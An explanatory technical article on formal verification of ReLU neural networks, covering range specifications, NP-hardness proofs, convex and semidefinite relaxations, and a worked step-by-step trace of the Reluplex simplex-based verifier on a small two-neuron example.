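# Specialised neural-network verifiers and how they compare: simplex-based, Boolean-linear and geometric methods for range verification

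## The question: do a network's outputs stay within a given range?

Neural-network verification applies formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware) to trained neural networks. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a range or other set of permitted outputs. It either proves that every input in the set gives a permitted output or finds an input that does not. Proving that the outputs stay within the permitted set is called range verification.

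Demand for verification came from systems in which a wrong output can do serious harm. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, at first relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes, which raised the question of how to show that the networks never give dangerous advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks with a solver built for the purpose. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) mentions one that worked on networks of 6 nodes and another that had difficulty with 26.

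Most verifiers since then exploit the shape of one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Some modify the simplex method for linear programming, and some combine Boolean search with linear programming. Others push whole sets of inputs through the layers, or split the problem into cases and bound each one.

### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

A feed-forward network computes its output one layer at a time. Layer k multiplies the vector from the layer before it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies the activation function to each entry:

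z(k) = W(k) h(k−1) + b(k)
h(k) = ReLU(z(k))

Here h(0) is the input x, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification starts, so only x varies. Every step except the ReLUs is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its input z is at or above zero, and it then outputs z. It is inactive when z is at or below zero, and it then outputs 0. Both phases give an output of 0 when z is exactly zero.

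When the phase of every neuron is fixed, each layer is an affine map, and so is the whole network. The inputs that produce a given pattern of phases form a convex set with flat sides, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) show layer by layer in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. The phases of the first layer amount to linear inequalities in x. Where these hold, the second layer's inputs are also affine in x, so its phases add more linear inequalities, and so on to the last layer. A linear region is a set of this kind, with one fixed pattern of phases. The term is used more loosely elsewhere. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six common definitions, of which this is the first. The affine functions of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary, so the network is a continuous, piecewise linear function.

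A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)
z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)
y = h1 + h2

The two diagonals of the input square are the lines where z1 or z2 equals zero. They cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern of phases.

| h1 | h2 | Triangle | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
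| active | active | right: −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | top: −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | bottom: x2 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | left: x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 0 |

The true range of y is therefore [0, 2], and y equals 2 along the whole right-hand edge of the square. So the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The property y ≤ 1.5 is false because at the input (1, 0) both neurons output 1 and y = 2.

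### Stating the property

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the problem as a single implication. Given a network f, an input set X and an output set Y, show that

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The simplest useful input set is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A polytope is a more general bounded convex set, described by finitely many linear inequalities that may each involve several coordinates. Output sets can also be unbounded, such as the half-space y ≤ 2.5, and verifiers handle these in the same way. In a convex specification, both sets are boxes or other polytopes, except that the output set may be unbounded. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools at the field's annual competition read such specifications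 from files in a standard format, VNNLIB.

Many verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside Y. They return SAT (satisfiable) if one exists and UNSAT if none does, in which case the property holds. Liu and colleagues use Y for the permitted outputs, as here, but *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the undesired ones.

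The number of queries a verifier needs depends on whether the permitted or the forbidden outputs form a convex set. Suppose the permitted set Y is convex, defined by m linear inequalities that must all hold. An output leaves Y as soon as it breaks one of them, so the region outside Y is a union of m half-spaces. That union is generally not convex, and a solver for linear constraints can require that every inequality in a list holds, but not that at least one fails. The verifier therefore runs m queries, one per inequality. The property holds if every query returns UNSAT and fails if any returns SAT. If instead the forbidden outputs form a convex set, one query is enough, because a counterexample must satisfy all of that set's inequalities together.

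*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) avoids the separate queries by adding layers to the network that compute how far the output is from breaking the property. Only the sign of one number then needs to be checked. For a polytope, this number comes from the maximum over its faces, which ReLUs can compute because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The worked network needs no maximum. Its new output is 2.5 − y, and the smallest value of this over the square is 0.5, so the property holds by a margin of 0.5. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies the form of the problem but does not make it easier to solve.

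A bound on regression error can be written directly as an output range. If the correct value is c throughout a small box of inputs, an error of at most ε means that f(x) lies between c − ε and c + ε. If the correct value is an affine function of x, Ehlers's formulation still works, because a single linear constraint can include both input and output variables. A curved function has to be approximated in pieces first. The same kind of two-sided bound applies to controllers. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a network that must not command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits.

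In some ACAS Xu properties the allowed outputs form a convex set, and in others the forbidden outputs do. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), scores five advisories and advises the one with the lowest score. The fifth property that Katz and colleagues define concerns an intruder approaching from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 feet. Together with the limits on the angles and speeds, this range makes the input set a box. The network must advise "strong right", so that score must be no higher than any of the other four. The allowed outputs therefore form a convex set with four faces, and each face needs its own query. Their third property places the intruder straight ahead and closing, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The forbidden outputs are then the convex set, and one query covers them.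 Input sets may also need splitting, as in the sixth property, where the angle to the intruder can lie in either of two separate ranges, which makes two boxes.

A classifier is robust if small changes to an input do not change its label. If each coordinate may move by at most δ, the input set is a box around the original point. The output set contains the outputs in which the correct label's score exceeds every other score, so for a classifier of the ten digits it has nine faces. Katz and colleagues also define a global version with no fixed starting point. They place two copies of the network side by side and require similar outputs whenever the two inputs are close. The set of close pairs is a polytope but not a box.

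Verification applies only to requirements that someone can state mathematically, which excludes much of what people want from a network. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly.

### What counts as an answer

An instance is one network with one specification and one time limit. A counterexample disproves the property and is easy to check by running the network on that input and looking at the output. A bare claim that the property holds can't be checked this way, so trusting it depends largely on the verifier's soundness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every instance. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "unknown".

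Authors define these terms differently. Liu and colleagues treat termination as a separate requirement and count a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on verifying stability certificates for control systems, uses completeness to mean only that a reported violation is real, so a tool that always returned "unknown" would still be complete.

Running the network on a large sample of inputs takes less computation than any of these methods and can find a counterexample. It cannot show that there is none, because even a small box contains infinitely many points. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". On the worked network, about 14 per cent of the input square violates the bound y ≤ 1.5, so a few dozen random inputs will almost certainly include a counterexample. If the false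 bound is raised to 1.99, only about one random input in 400 violates it, and at 1.999 only one in 4,000. Testing is still feasible at that rate because the network has only two input variables, but the sample cannot show how small the violating region might be, and with more input variables the region can be a smaller fraction of the input space.

An earlier method for certifying ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues regard as insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. Checking a regular grid of points does not prove this for the whole box either, because the network could still produce faulty outputs between the points.

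### First bounds from interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the least computationally demanding way to reason about all inputs at once. It passes a lower and an upper bound through the layers. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the results to the bias. The upper bound uses the opposite end of each input's interval. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives valid bounds on its output.

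On the worked network, z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], so y lies in [0, 4]. These bounds are sound, but the bound on y is twice as wide as the true range and settles neither property, because 4 is above both 2.5 and 1.5. It is too wide because interval arithmetic does not track how the neurons depend on each other. Only the corner (1, 1) makes h1 equal to 2 and only (1, −1) makes h2 equal to 2, but the bound adds the two maxima as if one input could reach both.

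The bounds are still useful for identifying unstable neurons, which are those that the known bounds allow to be in either phase over the input set. On the full square, both neurons are unstable. If the input set is shrunk to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], z1 and z2 both lie in [0, 1.5]. Both neurons are then active, and the network reduces to y = 2·x1, with range [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic still gives [0, 3] because it adds the neurons separately. Recovering the exact range requires a method that tracks how the variables depend on one another.

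### Linear programming and Boolean search

A linear-programming (LP) solver does this. It takes linear inequalities over real-valued variables and a linear function to maximise or minimise, and returns either an optimal point or a report that no point satisfies all the inequalities. The usual algorithm is the simplex method, which can take exponential time in the worst case but, as Ehlers notes, often outperforms the polynomial-time alternatives in practice. An LP solver cannot express max(0, z), but once a neuron's phase is fixed, the ReLU becomes a set of linear constraints: h = z and z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. With both neurons of the worked network active, the solver maximises 2·x1 over the right-hand triangle and returns 2.

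A satisfiability (SAT) solver searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several variables to have a given value. The solver assigns values one at a time. When all but one of the options in a clause have been ruled out, the solver sets the remaining variable to satisfy the clause. This is called unit propagation. When an assignment violates a clause, the solver backtracks, and modern solvers also derive a new clause from the failure to avoid repeating it. In verification, a Boolean variable can represent the phase of a neuron. In the worked network, an output above 2.5 requires h1 or h2 to be active, which is a clause. If the solver sets h1 to inactive, unit propagation sets h2 to active. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines this kind of search with a procedure for another domain, such as linear arithmetic.

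A crude but complete verifier can solve one LP for every pattern of phases. For the worked network, the four maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which proves y ≤ 2.5, and a point where y = 2 refutes y ≤ 1.5. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them match no input, but a verifier has to establish that without checking each one.

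## What theorems say about the difficulty of the problem

The crude verifier that solves one linear program per pattern of phases can double its work with each extra neuron. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and there is strong reason to doubt that any can, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. In verification, "yes" means a counterexample exists.

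### Writing a logic problem as a network

Katz and colleagues argued for hardness by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into verification. It asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause names three variables, possibly negated. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula from small components called gadgets:

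not(x) = 1 − x
or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
and(c1, ..., cm) = c1 + ... + cm

The "or" gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 when its three inputs are all 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the gadget outputs 1. The final sum reaches m only when all m clauses output 1, so as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, the output can equal m only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

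But inputs are real numbers, and linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a gadget, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this keeps x within ε of 0 or 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that it does not. The gadget's output is in the permitted range for every x between 0 and 1; at x = 2ε, for example, it is 0. Setting every input to ½ then makes every "or" gadget output 1, so even an unsatisfiable formula appears satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½. The only real numbers at which this is zero are 0 and 1, so requiring a zero output gives a correct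 translation.

The proof that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they gave no limit on how many digits the guessed input might need. Sälzer and Lange guess the phase of each ReLU instead. Once the phases are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve and, if it has a solution, has one of polynomial length. The same argument shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs, k, stays below a fixed limit, because the network needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs. Neurons whose phase is known from bounds do not count towards k.

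They also proved that hardness persists in very simple networks: one hidden layer, one output, and a box as the input set. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, using x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has 2n + m of them. With every input between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause is satisfied. The largest value of y is therefore n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and less than n/2 if it is not. Finding the upper end of an output range over a box is thus already hard for a network with one hidden layer.

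The hardness does not depend on unusual weights either. Sälzer and Lange prove it for deeper networks even when each weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The SAT ReLU benchmark later reused the 3-SAT encoding to test verifiers.

### What hardness leaves open: counting linear regions

NP-completeness describes the worst instances of a family of problems, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The hardness proof also needs a separate input for each logical variable, so with n variables the boundaries xᵢ = ½ alone cut the input box into 2ⁿ cells. A network with few inputs can have far fewer linear regions than combinations of neuron phases.

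In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, each neuron changes phase along a line. The nth line crosses each of the earlier n − 1 lines at most once, so they cut it into at most n pieces, each of which divides one existing region in two. Adding these up for all the lines gives at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Two lines make at most 4, the number in the worked network. Fifty lines make at most 1,276, although 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ patterns of phases. With d inputs, the bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, d), which for fixed d grows roughly as nᵈ.

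A verifier can list the regions without trying every pattern. It starts with the whole input set and processes the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. For each region found so far, it uses linear programs to check which phases of the next neuron occur there, and splits the region only if both do. The number of linear programs is at most about twice the number of regions times the number of neurons.

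Depth weakens this guarantee, because each layer can divide every region created by the previous layer, so the layers' bounds multiply. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, arranged in six hidden layers of 50. The first layer creates at most about 2.4 million regions, but the bound for all six layers is about 2 × 10³⁸. That is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to list.

Even a network with one input can have exponentially many regions. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each repeated application doubles the number of linear pieces, so ten applications use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces. Low input dimension therefore makes enumeration practical for shallow networks, but whether it is practical for deep ones depends on the number of regions that meet the input set, which may be much smaller than the bound.

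### The triangle relaxation

Most verifiers avoid listing regions by solving an easier problem, called a relaxation, that includes every behaviour the network can produce and some that it can't. If the relaxation satisfies the property, so does the network. A polynomial-time relaxation that was exact for every network would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so any fast relaxation is presumably inexact on some networks.

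The standard one for ReLU starts from known bounds l and u on a neuron's input z, with l below 0 and u above 0. Between these bounds, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing both is the triangle with those three corners. Its two lower sides are h = 0 and h = z. Its upper side joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it has slope u/(u − l). A point is inside the triangle when

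h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In 2017, Ehlers proposed replacing each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities. This relaxation turns the whole network into a single linear program.

In the worked network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The linear program reaches 3, for example at the input (1, 0), where the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5 although their true outputs are 1. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4 but does not prove the true property y ≤ 2.5.

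### The convex relaxation barrier

Many fast verifiers loosen the triangle further to avoid needing an LP solver. CROWN and DeepPoly, for example, keep one lower and one upper line for each neuron and pass these through the layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts these methods into a common framework. The framework covers every method that encloses each activation function separately between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over an interval of inputs. The triangle is the tightest such enclosure for ReLU, so no method in the framework can give a better bound than the triangle LP with the same intervals.

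Other verifiers solve a dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each of the network's equations, and every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the output. Salman and colleagues proved that, even when this method is applied to the exact network, with its ReLUs unrelaxed, the best bound is the same as the triangle's. On the worked network, the best bound from each of these methods is 3. Tighter intervals for z1 and z2 would not improve it, because −2 and 2 are already their exact bounds.

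The theorem does not say how far the triangle bound is from the truth, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They solved linear programs for every neuron to get the tightest intervals, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One of their networks classified MNIST images of handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its training had included deliberately misleading images. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, they compared four methods by the share of test images that each one either showed to be vulnerable or failed to prove robust:

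| Method | Shown vulnerable | Not proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attack | 15.86% | – |
| Exact mixed-integer solver, one-hour limit | 16.25% | 34.37% |
| Full triangle linear program | – | 61.59% |
| Faster approximation to it | – | 71.34% |

The exact solver proved robustness for about 27 per cent more of the test images than the triangle relaxation did, so the triangle's failures on those images came from the relaxation, not the network. The gap was much smaller on a network trained to suit this kind of verification, where the triangle left 17.24 per cent of images unproved and the exact solver left 14.45 per cent.

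Salman and colleagues also tested how much an image can change before its label could change. On the other MNIST networks, the largest change proved safe with the triangle relaxation was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which the attack altered the label. Part of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked, and the experiment used only ten images per dataset.

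The barrier applies to a single relaxation of the whole input set. Branch and bound avoids it by splitting the problem and relaxing each case separately. Another option is to tighten the relaxation itself.

### Tighter relaxations of one neuron or several

The triangle relates a neuron's output to z alone and ignores how the separate inputs combine to make z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still treat one neuron at a time, but they find the smallest convex set that relates its output to all of the inputs feeding it. For h1 in the worked network, their formula gives two upper bounds in place of one:

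h1 ≤ 1 + x1
h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The triangle's upper side, h1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, is the average of the bounds h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2, so it is weaker than the tighter of the two wherever they differ. For h2 the two bounds are 1 + x1 and 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 to h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

The relaxation can need about 3 × 10¹⁵ inequalities for one neuron with 50 inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a procedure that finds the inequality a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. An LP solver can then add inequalities only as needed. They also built a faster version that doesn't use an LP solver, and in their experiments it verified more instances than the full triangle linear program. The relaxation is the tightest possible only when the neuron's inputs range over a box. In later layers the inputs depend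 on each other, and enclosing them in a box loses information about that dependence.

Multi-neuron constraints keep some of it by including several outputs in one inequality. In the worked network, the input square confines z1 and z2 to the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. ReLU(z) is never more than |z|, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is again exact. The verifier kPoly derives constraints for small groups of neurons, and α,β-CROWN can add related constraints as cutting planes. A hundred unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a verifier has to choose which groups to use.

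### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h(h − z) = 0

The equation forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. An LP solver cannot handle the equation because it multiplies variables together. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, arranges the new variables in a matrix, and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of true products satisfies. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard solvers can handle if it is small enough.

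An equivalent way to picture the relaxation is to replace each variable with a vector and each product with a dot product. The variable's value becomes the vector's component along a fixed unit vector e. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons as the worked network to compare this with the triangle, and their constraints are simple enough to solve by hand here. Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, their vectors have length at most 1. The equation h(h − z) = 0 makes h perpendicular to h − z, so h lies on the sphere whose diameter is the vector z. The largest component along e on that sphere is (z·e + |z|)/2. Adding the two neurons and using z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives

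y ≤ x1·e + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

The first term is at most 1. The squared lengths of z1 and z2 add up to 2|x1|² + 2|x2|², which is at most 4, so their lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

For random networks with n inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons and weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the triangle bound grows at least as fast as n², while the SDP bound almost always grows no faster than n^1.5. The SDP improves on the triangle by treating the neurons jointly. For a single ReLU, the triangle is tighter.

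On a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers, the SDP left 18 per cent of images unproved and the triangle left all of them unproved. This comparison puts the triangle at a disadvantage because both methods used interval arithmetic to bound the hidden layers, not the tightest intervals available. On a network trained for verification with the triangle, the SDP left 20 per cent unproved and the triangle 22 per cent. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the triangle's linear program about 5.

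*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a still tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It splits each neuron into two parts, h and h − z, neither of which can be negative. Products of these parts cannot be negative either, so the relaxation also requires the matrix entries for them to be non-negative. A plot for the worked network's two neurons shows that this allows strictly fewer combinations of h1 and h2 than the SDP. On small networks with random weights, the relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two instances.

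Memory limits the size of network the semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation can handle. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore solve a much smaller, nonconvex problem. A solver can stop at a local optimum of that problem, which is not a valid bound unless a separate certificate shows that it is also the global optimum. Finding the certificate currently requires solving another SDP as large as the original, so the whole method does not yet scale. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

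Theory can guarantee that a relaxation is exact for some restricted networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) covers a related hierarchy of relaxations based on writing polynomials as sums of squares. Its result concerns networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other. The worked network has this structure, but an ordinary fully connected layer does not, because all its neurons share the same inputs.

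*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPs remain impractical for networks of more than about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation works on networks with millions. Its method builds some of the SDP's joint constraints into bound propagation and replaces the computationally demanding matrix condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The method is for input sets that are Euclidean balls. Enclosing such a set in a box is especially wasteful, because the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On five image classifiers, the method raised the share of images verified by 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods. These results do not show a similar gain for input sets that are already boxes.

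### Tightness and speed

These theorems do not establish which tool is faster on real instances. NP-completeness applies to every complete verifier, and the results on relaxations compare only the tightness of the bounds, not the time needed to compute them. A verifier with a loose but fast bound can split an instance into thousands of cases and solve them all before a verifier with a tighter relaxation has computed a single bound.

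Given unlimited time, an exact solver always does at least as well as a relaxation, but a time limit can reverse that order. Salman and colleagues found that exact solving also did better within an hour. Raghunathan and colleagues report the opposite for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Their semidefinite relaxation (SDP) left 20 per cent of images unproved, against 30 per cent for an exact mixed-integer method, presumably because some of the exact searches had not finished.

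## Reluplex and Marabou: a simplex method modified for ReLU

Reluplex is a complete verifier designed to avoid checking every pattern of phases. Katz and colleagues modified the simplex method from linear programming so that the values assigned to a neuron's input and output can temporarily violate its ReLU. The solver corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two phases only if the corrections keep failing. Marabou, which replaced Reluplex in 2019, no longer makes these corrections by default, but it still tries to solve each case before splitting it.

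### The simplex method in an SMT solver

An SMT solver uses simplex to decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. It doesn't look for the best solution, so it needs only the first phase of the textbook method.

The solver starts by giving each linear expression its own variable. For the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 1, it introduces s = x1 + x2 and gives s a lower bound of 1. Every constraint then becomes an equation plus bounds on single variables. The equations form the tableau, and each one defines one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. All variables start at zero, which satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds.

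An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it, so the equations stay true. The solver can't update a basic variable directly, so if one is out of bounds, the solver pivots. It picks a non-basic variable from the same equation, solves the equation for that variable, and substitutes the result into the other equations. In the example, s is 0 and needs to be at least 1. Swapping s with x1 gives x1 = s − x2. The solver can now set s to 1, which raises x1 to 1.

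A pivot helps only if the chosen variable has room to move in the right direction. To raise s, the solver needs x1 or x2 to be below its upper bound. If neither is, s cannot increase and the constraints have no solution. If all variables are within their bounds, their current values are a solution.

### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its input z and its output h. The tableau connects z to the previous layer and h to the next. The solver stores the condition h = ReLU(z) outside the tableau and first brings the variables within their bounds without enforcing it. It then finds a neuron that violates the condition and repairs it by setting z to h or h to ReLU(z). The repair can push other variables out of bounds, and fixing those can make another neuron violate its condition.

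The full procedure has these rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot₁, Pivot₂ | A basic variable is too small or too large | Swaps it with a non-basic variable that has room to move |
| Update | A non-basic variable is out of bounds | Moves it within its bounds |
| Failure | A basic variable is out of bounds and nothing in its equation has room to move | Ends the case as UNSAT |
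| Update_b | z and h disagree, z is non-basic and h is not negative | Sets z to h |
| Update_f | z and h disagree and h is non-basic | Sets h to ReLU(z) |
| PivotForRelu | z or h is basic | Makes it non-basic, so that an update can change it |
| ReluSplit | The bounds on z allow both phases | Creates an active case and an inactive case |
| ReluSuccess | All variables are within bounds and all neurons agree | Returns SAT |
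| deriveLowerBound, deriveUpperBound | An equation implies a tighter bound on its basic variable | Records the tighter bound |

The rules can be applied in any order. Katz and colleagues' implementation corrects every bound violation before it repairs a ReLU. For each neuron, it counts the repairs and the pivots that prepare for them, and splits the neuron when the count reaches five. They chose this limit by experiment.

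The split rule as written changes only the bounds on z, to z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. The solver must also impose h = z in the active case and h = 0 in the inactive case, because otherwise h could still differ from ReLU(z).

### The worked network step by step

To prove y ≤ 2.5 on the worked network, the solver searches for an input with y ≥ 2.5 and should return UNSAT. It starts with three equations:

a1 = z1 − x1 − x2
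a2 = z2 − x1 + x2
a3 = y − h1 − h2

The variables a1, a2 and a3 each have lower and upper bounds of 0, which together enforce the network's linear steps. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 cannot be negative, and z1 and z2 start without bounds. Bound tightening would shorten this run considerably, so this example omits it to show the other rules.

All values start at 0, and only y violates a bound. Since y is non-basic, the solver sets it to 2.5, which also raises a3 to 2.5. The solver then pivots a3 with h1, giving h1 = y − h2 − a3, and sets a3 back to 0, which raises h1 to 2.5. All bounds now hold, but neuron 1 has an input of 0 and an output of 2.5.

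The first ReLU repair sets z1 to 2.5, which raises a1 to 2.5. The solver swaps a1 with x1 and resets a1 to 0, which makes x1 equal to 2.5. It then swaps x1 with x2 and lowers x1 to its limit of 1, which makes x2 equal to 1.5. Only z1 can still be adjusted in the equation for x2, so the solver swaps x2 with z1 and lowers x2 to 1, which reduces z1 to 2. The variable a2 also leaves its bounds during these steps but is back at 0 by the end. The solver has reached the corner (1, 1), where the true output of neuron 1 is 2, but h1 is still 2.5.

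Since z1 and h1 are now both basic, the solver pivots h1 with h2 before it sets h1 to 2. To keep y at 2.5, h2 rises to 0.5, and now neuron 2 disagrees. The repairs continue like this:

| After this step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | Neuron that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y raised to 2.5, bounds restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z1 set to h1, bounds restored | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
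| h1 set to z1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| z2 set to h2, bounds restored | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h1 set to z1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| z2 set to h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 set to z1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

From the second row on, the input moves down the right-hand edge of the square, where the true value of y is 2. The tableau requires h1 + h2 to be 2.5, so there is always an excess of 0.5. Each repair of h1 moves this excess to neuron 2, so repairs alone can never end the run. After four updates and one preparatory pivot, neuron 1 reaches the threshold of five, and the solver splits it.

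If neuron 1 is inactive, h1 is 0 and y = h2. The solver must also split neuron 2, because h2 can still be 2.5 as long as it is allowed to differ from max(0, z2). If neuron 2 is inactive too, y is 0. If it is active, y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2.

If neuron 1 is active, the solver also has to split neuron 2. With neuron 2 inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is again at most 2. With both active, pivoting turns the equation for y into y = 2·x1. Once x1 is at its upper bound of 1, y is 2 and nothing in the equation can raise it, so the Failure rule applies. All four cases fail, so the answer is UNSAT. Without bound tightening, late splitting saves no work here, since the solver still checks all four patterns.

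A satisfiable query can end much sooner. To refute y ≤ 1.5, the solver searches for y ≥ 1.5. The same first steps, with 1.5 in place of 2.5, lead to the input (1, 0.5), where z1 and h1 are both 1.5 but z2 is 0.5 and h2 is 0. If the solver pivots h1 with y and then sets h2 to 0.5, y rises to 2. Every condition now holds, so the solver has found the counterexample (1, 0.5) without a split.

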